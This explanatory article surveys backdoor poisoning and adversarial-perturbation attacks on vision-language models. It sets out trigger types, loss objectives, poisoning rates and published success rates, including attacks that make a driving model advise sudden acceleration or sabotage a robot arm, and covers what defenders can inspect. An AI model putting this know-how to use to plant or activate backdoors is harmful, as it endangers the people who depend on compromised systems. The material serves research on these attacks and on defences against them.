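# Explicit triggers and global adversarial perturbations in attacks on multimodal models, and why each is hard to detect

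## What counts as a trigger, a perturbation and a backdoor

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts other kinds of input besides text, usually images, and writes text. Such models caption photographs, answer questions about them and interpret camera images in some robots and self-driving systems. Attackers can target them through the prompt, the image or the training data. They can alter an image in many ways, because a single photograph contains hundreds of thousands of numbers that they can change slightly without anyone noticing.

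A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output when a particular signal, the trigger, is present and behave normally otherwise. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers and visible triggers, such as a small square in the corner of a picture. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model go wrong on it. The classic version spreads faint noise over the whole image and leaves the model unchanged. In attacks on multimodal models, the two now overlap. Some attackers train a model to respond to faint noise, and others get backdoor-like behaviour from an unmodified model. So a defender who knows only that an attack uses "a trigger" does not know whether to examine the weights (the numbers that training sets), the training data or the incoming images.

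Most of the evidence comes from open models small enough for a university group to fine-tune, such as LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and Qwen2.5-VL. It is mostly unknown how far the published success rates apply to the largest commercial systems.

### How an image reaches the language model

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on vision-language models, describes the usual design as a chain of three components. The vision encoder E turns the image x into a list of vectors, v = E(x). A connector P, which other papers call a projector or adaptor, converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words, z = P(v). The language model receives z together with the vectors for the user's prompt q, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

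p(y | x, q) = p(y₁ | x, q) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, q) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, q) × …

In this design the language model receives the image only through the encoder's output, so whoever controls that output controls all the information the model has about the image. A small change can also have a large effect because each token in the formula depends on the tokens before it, so changing the opening words can change the rest of the answer.

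Connectors differ between models. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL use a lightweight projection, while InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 use a Q-Former, which in InstructBLIP compresses the visual information before passing it on. The connector has few parameters compared with the language model, and all visual information passes through it, so *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) describes it as an attractive place for an attacker to intervene.

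Developers seldom train the vision encoder themselves. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, explain why with the example of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on more than 400 million image-text pairs. Few groups can afford to repeat that, so they download the trained encoder, and many keep its weights frozen to avoid degrading it while they train the other components. LLaVA uses a version of CLIP in this way, and MiniGPT-4 uses another public encoder, EVA. Many products therefore contain the same encoder. An attacker can compute noise against a public copy without access to the finished product, or circulate a doctored copy and wait for developers to build on it.

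An encoder in a multimodal model also passes on much more than an encoder in a classifier. Liu and Zhang put the usual classification feature at around 512 numbers, while the internal states that a language model receives can contain more than 40,000. This makes precise control harder for the attacker but also gives them more to gain, because these vectors carry colour, setting and background as well as the name of the main object.

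### Perturbations and their budget

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. Leaving aside changes to the prompt, which they also allow, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ such that

F(x′, q) ≠ F(x, q), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where F is the whole model. As it stands this asks only for a different answer. A targeted attack asks for a particular one, and against a model that writes free text the target may be a full sentence of the attacker's choosing.

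The number ε is the perturbation budget, which limits the distance between x′ and x. Image attacks usually measure this distance by the largest change to any single value, called the L∞ norm. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, each value can change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 48/255 allow changes of about 6%, 13% and 19%.

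The budget limits how much each colour value can change, but not how many values change. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values, and the attacker may shift all of them at once. A patch, by contrast, may be any colour but covers only a few pixels, so it is hard to say which of the two attacks is "smaller". Papers also disagree on what counts as faint. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) alters images by at most 8/255, while *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses a default of 32/255 for whole-image noise. Noise of that strength may well be visible on a white wall or a clear sky.

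An ordinary adversarial perturbation fits one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single, very small pattern could make a classifier mislabel most natural images, and that patterns computed for one network often worked on others. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) writes the requirement as a pair of constraints on the pattern u:

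‖u‖ ≤ ε, and P[ k(x + u) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x. With δ = 0.2, for instance, the same pattern has to change the label on at least 80% of images drawn from the same source. The attacker finds u by optimization, that is, by repeated small adjustments against a sample of images until enough of them flip. Once found, it costs nothing to reuse. That property makes universal perturbations resemble triggers, and researchers have since carried the idea over from classifiers to multimodal models, where the same kind of pattern can bring out a whole sentence.

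### Backdoors and the two conditions

The papers on backdoored multimodal models use different symbols for what is essentially the same pair of conditions. Write F₀ for the original model, F* for the backdoored one, T(x) for the image with the trigger in it and y* for the output the attacker wants. Then

F*(x, q) ≈ F₀(x, q) on clean images, and

F*(T(x), q) ≈ y* on triggered ones.

In these formulas the trigger is in the image, but it can also be in the prompt or in both. The first condition hides the backdoor from a buyer who tests the model on ordinary pictures, and the second makes the backdoor useful to the attacker.

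The sign ≈ covers several kinds of failure, because a backdoored multimodal model, unlike a backdoored classifier, doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels. *BackdoorVLM* sorts these failures into five types. The model may refuse to answer, add an advertisement to a normal answer, or drop its safety rules and comply with a harmful request. It may also swap one concept for another in an otherwise sound description, or describe every triggered image as if it were a different picture. Prodhan and colleagues aim for output that still reads as a sensible caption when the inserted text is removed, so a reader who skims the answers may notice nothing wrong.

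*BackdoorVLM* also separates attackers by how much of the training they control. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples amounts to minimizing

L(clean examples) + λ · L(poisoned examples),

where L measures how far the model's answers are from the answers in the data. A data-level attacker can only slip examples into the training set. The victim's own training procedure does the rest, with the same L for both terms and λ = 1. A training-level attacker runs the training and can choose a different λ or write an entirely different loss, for example one that punishes any drift in normal behaviour. Somebody who publishes a ready-made model is in that stronger position.

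Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, also require that an unmodified model not produce the target when it receives the same triggered image. This matters in practice because the triggers they use during poisoning are small pictures pasted into a corner, and an unmodified model may well mention a dog if the corner contains a picture of one. The requirement also reflects what is unique to a backdoor, that the response comes from something put into the model. A universal perturbation fails this test by design because it works on the unmodified model.

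The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines a *backdoor pattern* in its glossary as "a transformation or insertion applied to a data sample" that triggers behaviour chosen by the attacker in a model already compromised by backdoor poisoning. Its example is a square of white pixels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy behind that entry, lists evasion (fooling a finished model with altered inputs) and backdoor poisoning as separate attacks on predictive systems.

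AnyDoor, an attack by Lu and colleagues, uses a perturbation to make a model behave as if it had a backdoor, without poisoning data or changing weights. The attacker adds the same perturbation to every image the model receives. The model is meant to answer normally unless the prompt contains a chosen word, in which case it produces a chosen sentence. Lu and colleagues explain the resemblance to a backdoor by timing. A conventional backdoor attacker prepares the harm during training and activates it later, while an adversarial attacker does both at once. AnyDoor separates the two steps, as a backdoor does, but carries out both after the model is deployed.

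Other researchers disagree on how to classify AnyDoor. Jiang and colleagues group it with backdoors and data poisoning. Liu and Zhang include it in a comparison of backdoor attacks, with a dash in the column for the compromised model component. *BackdoorVLM* treats universal perturbation attacks as a distinct threat model and excludes them, while Prodhan and colleagues place AnyDoor between the two families. Two terms capture the practical difference, which matters more than the label. A planted backdoor is put into the weights through poisoned data or altered training. A test-time backdoor is backdoor-like behaviour that an attacker obtains from an unmodified model by perturbing its inputs. Scanning the weights cannot reveal a test-time backdoor, because the attack does not change them.

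### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, and it depends on what counts as a match. In one of their tests, Lu and colleagues report a rate of 57.5% when the answer had to match the target sentence exactly and 61% when it only had to contain that sentence. When the target is a concept or a tone rather than a fixed string, evaluators have to decide how similar an output must be to count as a success.

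The success rate also needs a comparison with inputs that carry no trigger, because only the gap between the two rates shows that the model has learned a rule. In *BackdoorVLM*'s jailbreak results, where success means compliance with a harmful request, the untouched LLaVA-1.5-7B already complied 35.6% of the time. After poisoning with a small image patch as the trigger, it complied 26.1% of the time without the patch and 32.3% with it. The patch had added only about six points, and the model still complied slightly less often than before poisoning, though 32.3% alone would look like a partly working backdoor. A different trigger, a second picture blended into the image, raised the rate from 0 to 95.4%.

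Researchers test the first condition, normal behaviour on clean inputs, with ordinary benchmarks, and the result again depends on which model they use for comparison. In the same experiments, the poisoned LLaVA models scored about 126 on a standard caption metric, compared with 106 for the original, and lost about a point and a half on question answering. The caption score was probably higher because the clean part of the fine-tuning set included captions from the same collection as the test. A backdoored model can therefore outperform the model it came from, so good benchmark results are not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

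The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. *BackdoorVLM* works at about 1%, which would be 200 examples in a set of 20,000. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, take 5% as typical of a realistic attack and point out that a training batch may then contain one poisoned example or none, which gives a defence very little signal. Absolute numbers can be more informative than percentages. Xu and colleagues report effects from as few as 50 poisoned examples, equal to roughly 1.4% of their clean set of 3,500, and a defender who checks examples by hand has to find those 50. The poisoning rate does not apply to an attacker who rewrites the encoder directly or never touches the training.

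### Explicit, implicit and global

*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls a text trigger explicit when the attacker uses particular characters or sentences, and implicit when the attacker uses a writing style or sentence structure. The same distinction works for images. An explicit trigger is a specific pattern that the attacker adds to the input, such as a coloured patch or a fixed string. An implicit trigger is a property that ordinary inputs can have, such as an object in the scene, a common word, a style, or a mismatch between the image and the text. Users can therefore set off an implicit trigger by accident, which hardly ever happens with a well-chosen patch.

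A global perturbation is a small change spread over all or nearly all the pixels of an image. If a model has been through training that taught it to respond to a faint perturbation, that perturbation is a noise trigger. Strictly speaking a fixed noise pattern is also a definite thing that the attacker adds, so "explicit trigger" and "global perturbation" are not true opposites. They are two familiar bundles of properties. The patch is visible, sits in one place, has a shape that the attacker picked at will and works only on a model that the attacker has altered. The universal perturbation is faint, covers the image, comes out of an optimization and works on a model as its developer left it. People who contrast the two are usually contrasting all of these properties together, and it helps to ask about them separately:

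- Can a person see the signal?
- Does it sit in one place, or does it cover the image?
- Did the attacker choose it freely or find it by optimization?
- Did the attacker change the model?

Each answer affects a different defence. Visibility determines whether a human reviewer has any chance of spotting the signal. Location determines whether it helps to crop the image, cover parts of it or search for a small suspicious region. The way the attacker arrived at the signal indicates what access they needed and how much the training had to change the model. A white square has no special effect on an untouched model, so its effect as a trigger comes entirely from the poisoning. An optimized pattern exploits responses that the encoder already has, so the attacker needs access to that encoder or a similar one but can change the weights less, or not at all. Inspecting the model can help only if the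 attack changed it.

None of these answers determines the others. Fang and colleagues describe several older attacks on image classifiers that show this. One blends a second picture into the whole image at low opacity, another hides its signal in the slow variations of brightness across the image, and a third bends the entire picture very slightly. All three alter the whole image without needing to search for an adversarial pattern. AnyDoor does optimize its pattern, but some versions confine it to four small patches in the corners or to a narrow frame around the edge, and only the "pixel" version is a global perturbation.

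AnyDoor and four other recent attacks are hard to classify without the four questions. BadVision, from Liu and Zhang, combines optimized noise with an altered vision encoder. FreqDoor, from Prodhan and colleagues, treats an image as a sum of wave patterns and takes the strength of some waves from a second image. The programmable backdoor of Lin and colleagues lets the attacker compute new triggers for new target captions after the poisoning. Shadowcast, from Xu and colleagues, hides noise in training images and needs no noise afterwards.

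| Attack | Visible? | Where is the signal? | Chosen or optimized? | Model changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyDoor, Lu and colleagues | Noise faint or visible, trigger word readable | Whole image (pixel version) plus a word in the prompt | Noise optimized, word chosen | No |
| BadVision, Liu and Zhang | Faint | Whole image | Optimized | Yes, the vision encoder |
| FreqDoor, Prodhan and colleagues | Faint | Whole image | Mixed in from a chosen picture | Yes, by fine-tuning |
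| Programmable backdoor, Lin and colleagues | Faint in its noise version | Top-left corner | Optimized | Yes, by poisoned data |
| Shadowcast, Xu and colleagues | Faint in training images | Training images only, nothing added to later queries | Optimized | Yes, by poisoned data |

Shadowcast is the hardest attack to classify in these terms. Its poisoned images appear to match their captions, which is called clean-label poisoning, whereas in dirty-label poisoning the image and text visibly disagree. A model trained on these images misdescribes ordinary photographs of a chosen subject, for instance by identifying one politician as another. If there is a trigger, it is the subject itself, which makes it implicit. Xu and colleagues call the attack data poisoning rather than a backdoor, and the NIST taxonomy separates targeted poisoning, probably the closest entry, from backdoor poisoning. *BackdoorVLM*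 nevertheless counts Shadowcast among the backdoor attacks. Both classifications are defensible, but in either case the user's image contains no suspicious pattern to detect.

The programmable backdoor's training images contain plainly visible pictures in the corner, but its later triggers can be faint noise that affects the encoder in a similar way. Inspecting the training data therefore means looking for something different than when inspecting incoming images.

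### What a defender can inspect

Vassilev and colleagues divide an AI system into its data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying it, and the software around it. A defender against these attacks has all four parts to examine.

- The training data. Whoever fine-tunes the model can look for patches, for captions that do not match their images and for examples with unusual statistics. This can work only if the poison passed through data the defender holds. A developer who downloads a doctored encoder may have a spotless dataset of their own.
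- The weights. A defender with the model file can compare it with a trusted copy, if there is one, or use trigger inversion, a method that searches for a small input change which makes the model behave as if backdoored. An altered encoder, such as BadVision's, is at least there to be found. AnyDoor leaves the file identical to the original.
- Incoming inputs. A filter can examine images and prompts for anomalies, or blur, compress and otherwise clean the images before the model processes them. This applies whether or not anyone changed the model, so long as the query carries a signal at all, and Shadowcast's queries carry none.
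- Outputs. Monitoring can catch a fixed slogan that keeps returning. It has a harder time with a fluent, plausible description of something that is not in the picture, unless somebody compares the description with the image.

Few defenders have access to all four. A hospital that rents a model over the internet can examine its own images and prompts and the model's answers. The company that built the model has the weights and its own fine-tuning data, but it usually cannot verify how the vision encoder was trained.

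## Explicit triggers in images and text

Explicit triggers date back to BadNets, an attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described in 2017. They added a fixed pattern to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to a class of their choice. In their best-known demonstration, a classifier of American road signs mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Researchers still use BadNets as the baseline for newer attacks and have since repeated it on multimodal models, where the attacker changes a written answer instead of a label.

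### How training ties a trigger to an output

A training example for a multimodal model consists of an image, a prompt and the desired answer. To poison one, the attacker adds the trigger to the image or the prompt and replaces the answer. For example, the attacker might add a made-up word to a question about a photograph of a bus and change the answer from "red" to a polite refusal. The victim then fine-tunes the model on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples, which gradually makes the model more likely to give the answers in those examples.

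A few poisoned examples can be enough because training pushes hardest where the model is furthest from the required answer. If the model gives the next token of that answer a probability p, the loss for the token is −log p. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's score (the raw number that the model converts into a probability) is p − 1. A refusal is a very unlikely reply to a question about a bus, so p is close to 0 and the size of the derivative is close to its maximum of 1. For a clean answer that the model already gives with p = 0.9, the size is only 0.1.

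The poisoned examples also all train the model to refuse. On their own they would teach it to refuse everything, but the clean examples, perhaps 99% of the set, train it not to refuse when the trigger is absent. Only the trigger separates the two groups, and no clean example contains it, so nothing in the data contradicts the attacker's rule.

All this assumes that the model can detect the trigger. If it can't, it can't distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones, and it sometimes produces the attacker's output in normal use. This happened in one experiment in *BackdoorVLM*, where the attacker wanted LLaVA-1.5-7B to call cars bananas. With a small image patch as the trigger, the model did so 17.1% of the time when the patch was present and 11.2% when it was absent. With a made-up word in the prompt as the trigger, the rates were 73.0% and 0.0%.

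Ordinary testing could catch the leaky version, since testers would soon notice a model that reports bananas in one car photograph out of nine. It would miss the other version, because a benchmark measures average behaviour on typical inputs, and the backdoor doesn't affect the score if none of them contains the made-up word. Adding more typical questions doesn't help. Testers can't try triggers at random either, because a black-and-white patch of just 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, about 10³⁰. The detection method called trigger inversion therefore works backwards from the model instead of guessing.

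### What the attacker has to control

The attacker must influence the training data or the weights before deployment, then get the trigger into an input afterwards. An attacker who uses the model themselves can type the trigger word or upload the doctored picture. To target somebody else's conversation with the model, the attacker must get the trigger into something the victim supplies, such as a picture from a website or a label in front of a camera.

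Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Under the Skin* that text triggers are easier to plant than image triggers but harder to use. A few malicious fine-tuning examples can be enough to plant a text trigger, while many developers keep the vision encoder frozen. But a reader may notice an odd word in a sentence, or a filter for improbable text may flag it. By contrast, an attacker can add a pattern to an image without making it fit any grammar.

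Data poisoning requires the least access beforehand, but it leaves evidence behind, because the altered examples sit in the developer's own files.

An attacker who controls the whole training process avoids this. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, presents two such attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, which he and his colleagues first published in 2024. In both, a trigger in the image makes the model insert text chosen by the attacker into its answer. Both use custom loss functions to preserve the model's normal performance and, according to *BackdoorVLM*, train only the connector.

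Lyu stresses that these attacks don't require access to the original training data. VLOOD uses images from a different distribution than that data, and Wang and colleagues report that it compromised models including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 on captioning and question answering. An attacker can therefore download a public model, fine-tune it on whatever images they have and publish the result under a plausible name, but they must still persuade someone to adopt it. They can also attack further up the supply chain by compromising only the vision encoder, as the older BadEncoder does with a white patch.

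### How words compare with patches

*BackdoorVLM*, the most systematic comparison of triggers so far, tests twelve data-poisoning attacks on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Three of the attacks use text triggers, five use image triggers and four combine the two. The clean training set contains 20,000 captions, question-answer pairs and dialogues. For the main results, the benchmark adds about 200 poisoned examples and fine-tunes the language model and the connector, with the vision encoder frozen.

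The benchmark defines each of its five attack goals so that a program can check whether the attack worked. For refusal, the model must produce one exact sentence. For malicious injection, the answer must end with a fixed phrase. A jailbreak counts as successful if the reply to a harmful request opens with a set phrase of compliance. For concept substitution, the model must write "banana" where it should write "car", and for perceptual hijacking, it must describe any triggered image as the *Mona Lisa*.

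The table gives the success rates for five of the twelve attacks when the trigger is present, at a poisoning rate of about 1%. The first figure in each cell is for LLaVA and the second for Qwen.

| Trigger | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Car to banana | *Mona Lisa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One made-up word | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| Small patch | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
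| Second picture blended over the image | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
| Wave pattern over the image | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 34.6 | 25.1 / 23.4 | 8.6 / 4.5 |
| Made-up word plus small patch | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 77.5 / 38.8 | 98.7 / 98.5 |

Text triggers are far more reliable. All three kinds (one odd word, several odd words, or an ordinary sentence about having watched a film) succeeded at least 97.6% of the time on four of the five goals. The exception was making the model describe cars as bananas, which the film sentence achieved only 18.2% of the time on Qwen. This goal is harder because the model has to swap the words in many different sentences instead of learning one fixed string, and because it is also trained on clean pictures of cars, where the correct output has no swap.

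The patch, the classic BadNets trigger, almost completely failed at this poisoning rate. Its jailbreak figures overstate its effect, since the models often complied without it. A frozen encoder makes a patch harder to plant but does not prevent it. When the benchmark raised the poisoning rate to 5%, or 1,000 examples, with the encoder still frozen, the patch made LLaVA refuse 99.3% of the time, produce the injected phrase 95.5% of the time and break the safety rules 97.1% of the time. The attack achieved the *Mona Lisa* goal only 59.5% of the time, but this rose to 98.4% when fine-tuning included the encoder. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, gave the attacker similar results.

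*BackdoorVLM* suggests that a blended picture works much better than a patch because models more easily associate changes to a large area with an output. Heat maps of the model's attention on two sample images fit this explanation. Attention was concentrated on the patch but spread across the blended picture, so part of the blended pattern may be enough to trigger the backdoor. But the wave pattern also covers the whole image, and it did about as badly as the patch. The benchmark attributes this to the models' robustness to frequency-domain triggers, which restates the result more than it explains it. The blended picture also worked much less well on Qwen than on LLaVA, and the reason is unclear.

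LLaVA models trained to refuse when they received both a trigger word and an image patch learned to rely on the word alone. They refused 100% of the time when given only the word and never when given only the patch, although combining the two should keep either part from setting off the backdoor by itself.

This happens partly because the benchmark's training data never penalized the shortcut. A follow-up experiment included examples that contained only one half of the trigger and kept the normal answer. For VL-Trojan, an attack that optimizes its patch and text instead of choosing them freely, LLaVA's refusal rate then fell to 9.3% with the text alone but stayed at 98.8% with both. With a patch of random noise and a made-up word, the text alone still triggered refusals 79.1% of the time. An attacker who takes enough trouble can therefore make the attack require both parts, and a defender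 who tests a suspected word alone could see almost no effect.

These figures come from two seven-billion-parameter models, each fine-tuned on a fairly small dataset, so the threshold between 200 and 1,000 examples is unlikely to hold for other models or datasets.

### When the deployed model sees different data

In most of these experiments the poisoned examples resemble the test examples, but a real attacker may not know what the finished model will be used on. They might poison photographs, for instance, and later want the trigger to work on drawings or on questions in a different style. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks Against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (2025) tested backdoors on images and text from different domains than the training data. It also introduced an attack called MABA, which reached a success rate of over 97% with 0.2% of the training examples poisoned, or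 40 in a set of 20,000.

MABA's triggers are designed not to depend on the subject matter. In the text, the attack puts symbols around words according to their part of speech, which can be done in a sentence on any topic. In the image, it places a pattern in the regions that matter most to the model's answer, so that the trigger competes with the content the model would otherwise use.

*BackdoorVLM* later tested a version of MABA with a simpler way of finding those regions. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack succeeded 96.2% to 100% of the time on the four easier goals. But the text symbols alone succeeded 86.8% to 100% of the time, while the image pattern alone never exceeded 1.5%. The careful placement in the image seems to have contributed little in that setting. It may well contribute more when the domain shifts, which is the case its designers intended it for, but the benchmark did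 not test this.

### A visible patch that changes the model very little

With an arbitrary patch, training has to create the whole link to the target. BadCLIP, from 2024, reduces that work by optimizing the patch first. The victim is CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that produce comparable vectors. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, give the training objective for models of this type. For image i, with vector vᵢ and caption vector tᵢ, the image-to-text half of the loss is

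−log [ exp(sim(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ],

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, the sum runs over all the captions in the batch and τ is a scaling constant. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption. Training raises it by moving matching vectors together and others apart.

The BadCLIP attacker begins with the ordinary, unpoisoned encoders. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels of the patch so that images containing it produce vectors close to those of the target text, for example a description of a banana. This amounts to minimizing

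−average of cos( E(T(x)), t* ),

where T(x) is the image with the patch, E is the image encoder and t* is the vector of a target description. The attacker poisons the training data only after this step.

By then, the encoder already places triggered images fairly near the banana captions. The probability p in the loss is higher than it would be for a random patch, so the push, again of strength 1 − p, is smaller and training has less to change. Liang and colleagues say that aligning the patch this way reduces changes to the original parameters, though only to a certain extent.

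A trigger can therefore be easy to see in an image but change the model only slightly. This weakens any detection method that looks for noticeable changes in the weights or internal vectors caused by poisoned training. It also makes the backdoor harder to remove by fine-tuning on clean data, because the attack relies partly on responses CLIP had before poisoning. For the same reason, an optimized patch should have some effect on a clean copy of CLIP.

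BadCLIP++ extends the attack with a patch that resembles a QR code, which people are used to seeing on posters and packaging, and places it at random positions. The original attack replaced a poisoned image's caption with a target description, so a defender could look for captions that didn't match their pictures. BadCLIP++ instead inserts a phrase about the target into the existing caption, which keeps most of the text accurate. This weakens the poisoning, so the attacker compensates by choosing examples whose altered captions together lie close to the target in embedding space. In the standard setting, the attacker poisons 1,500 of 500,000 examples (0.3%).

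The optimization of the patch has changed too. BadCLIP compared triggered images with individual positive and negative examples. BadCLIP++ draws the vectors of all triggered images into a tight cluster and moves the centre of that cluster towards the centre of genuine images of the target. An attacker who also controls training can add further terms to the loss. One of them is

Σₙ Fₙ (Θₙ − Θ₀,ₙ)²,

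in which Θₙ is a weight, Θ₀,ₙ is its original value and Fₙ is an estimate of how much that weight matters for normal tasks. The term penalizes the poisoned model for moving away from the clean one, most of all where a change would show up in ordinary performance.

Liang and colleagues report a success rate of 99.99% on digital images at the 0.3% poisoning rate, 11.4 percentage points above the attacks they compared it with. The rate stayed above 99.90% against nineteen defences, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than 0.8%. In physical tests the attack succeeded 65.03% of the time, which is still dangerous, but the drop shows that physical conditions can destroy much of a finely optimized pattern. The attack targeted models that match images with texts, such as CLIP, ALBEF and BLIP. The figures don't transfer directly to a system like LLaVA, in which a connector and a language model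 also process the encoder's output.

The paper also offers a mathematical argument for why the backdoor survives. Clean fine-tuning normally wears a backdoor away, especially one planted with few examples, because the clean data produce most of the updates. Liang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the clean and backdoor objectives do not pull against each other:

⟨∇L(clean), ∇L(backdoor)⟩ ≥ 0.

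If this holds, a sufficiently small step that improves the model on clean data does not, to a first approximation, weaken the backdoor. The result requires that the triggered images already lie very close to the target class, that the target class is well separated from the others, and that fine-tuning stays within a small region around the poisoned weights. The proof explains why light fine-tuning may fail, but a defender can move the weights outside that region, and the proof does not guarantee that the backdoor would survive heavier retraining.

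### Setting off a text backdoor with an image

Wang and colleagues asked whether an image could trigger a backdoor that an attacker had planted using only text. If it could, the attack might still work after a defender discovered the trigger word and blocked it in prompts.

Their idea depends on the fact that in models like LLaVA the language model receives the connector's output and the word vectors in a single sequence. Suppose a backdoored model responds to the vector w of its trigger word wherever that vector appears. An attacker can then look for a change δ to the image such that

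P(E(x + δ)) contains w, or something close to it, at some position.

The attacker needs the model's weights and must know the original trigger, but makes no further change to the model. The prompt contains nothing unusual.

Wang and colleagues planted text backdoors in 13 models from the LLaVA-1.6, InternVL-3, Qwen-VL and Gemma-3 families. Combining each model with four target behaviours and four types of trigger produced 208 poisoned versions. In most of their experiments, they then directly overwrote some of the image's vectors with those of the trigger. This tests whether the trigger's source affects the language model's response, but an attacker cannot do it by uploading a picture.

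The effect varied widely by model and type of trigger. With a plain black image and a tenth of its vectors overwritten, one version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B refused 97.5% of requests, up from 2%. The refusal rate for the corresponding version of LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B rose only from 3.5% to 4%. On ordinary photographs, a single-word trigger took LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B from never refusing to always refusing. Another type of trigger produced a 35.5% refusal rate on the same model, and the remaining two had practically no effect.

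The paper's headline claim is that moving the trigger to the image can raise the success rate by up to 330%. That figure matches a result for Gemma-3-4B, in which the original text trigger worked on only 18.5% of photographs and ten inserted vectors worked on 80%. The percentage increase is large in large part because the text trigger's success rate was so low.

Overwriting the image vectors had no effect on Llama-3.2-11B at any level that Wang and colleagues tried, although two of the four text triggers for refusal worked every time on ordinary photographs. This model uses cross-attention, in which separate layers pass image information to the language model, rather than putting image and word vectors in one sequence. Wang and colleagues suggest cross-attention as a possible defence. This is plausible, but they tested only one model with this design, and they note that an attacker might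 adapt by targeting the attention layers.

Other versions misbehaved on images even without a trigger. Every refusal version of InternVL-3-14B refused to describe ordinary photographs. Wang and colleagues had trained the models on text alone, and adding any image apparently disrupted the rule they had learned. The team excluded 26 of the 208 versions from this part of the analysis because they always produced the target output or gave only empty or non-English answers. A basic test with images would reveal backdoors like these.

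The evidence on actual images is weaker. Wang and colleagues tried to alter 100 photographs for each of eight poisoned model versions, with up to 500 attempts per photograph. They found working images for five of the eight, succeeding with all 100 photographs for LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, 83 for InternVL-3-2B, 48 for InternVL-3-1B, and 4 each for InternVL-3-8B and one version of Gemma-3-4B. They found none for the two 7B LLaVA models or another version of Gemma-3-4B.

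LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B gave the attacker's hostile reply every time the researchers wrote the trigger vectors directly into the image's positions. When they had to produce those vectors by changing pixels, the search ran out of attempts on all 100 photographs. The language model would have responded to the right input, but the researchers could not get the encoder and connector to produce it within that limit. Blocking the trigger word therefore removes the easiest way to activate the backdoor, but how much protection remains depends on the encoder and on how long the attacker is willing to search.

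## Implicit triggers that ordinary inputs can contain

A defender who discovers a made-up trigger word can block it without inconveniencing anyone, but blocking the word "red" in a clothes shop's search box would disrupt ordinary searches. Attackers who choose implicit triggers rely on this difficulty. They still have to influence the training data or the weights, but ordinary users and scenes can then supply the trigger, so nobody has to doctor a picture or add a strange word to a prompt.

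In exchange, the attacker loses some control over when the backdoor activates. How much depends on how common the trigger is. Researchers have tried triggers ranging from a colour word to an upside-down cup.

### Objects in front of a camera

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) presented BadVLMDriver, which they describe as the first backdoor attack on vision-large-language driving models that physical objects can trigger. The driving model takes a camera image and recommends an action in words, and conventional software turns the recommendation into control signals. The attacker is a supplier with full access to the model who gives the car's developer a backdoored version.

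To make the training examples, the attacker uses an image-editing model to add an object to road photographs and a language model to rewrite the driving advice. The attacker trains the model on each edited photograph together with the original and the clean model's advice for the original. The two images differ only in the object, so the model can learn the rule from fewer examples.

The tests covered five objects (a traffic cone, a football, a balloon, a rose and a fire hydrant) and two models. When a pedestrian was holding a red balloon, the attack produced advice to accelerate suddenly 92% of the time. The false attack rate on real-world data was 0.3%. At that rate, a car that consulted the model once a second would receive such advice about eleven times an hour if the errors were evenly spread.

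Later work uses triggers other than single objects. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the state of an object or a detail in the background to sabotage a robot arm. The attack targets π0, an open model that takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements instead of text.

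π0 generates a movement by starting from random noise ε and shifting it step by step towards a useful action A. During training it sees mixtures of the two,

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ running from 0 to 1,

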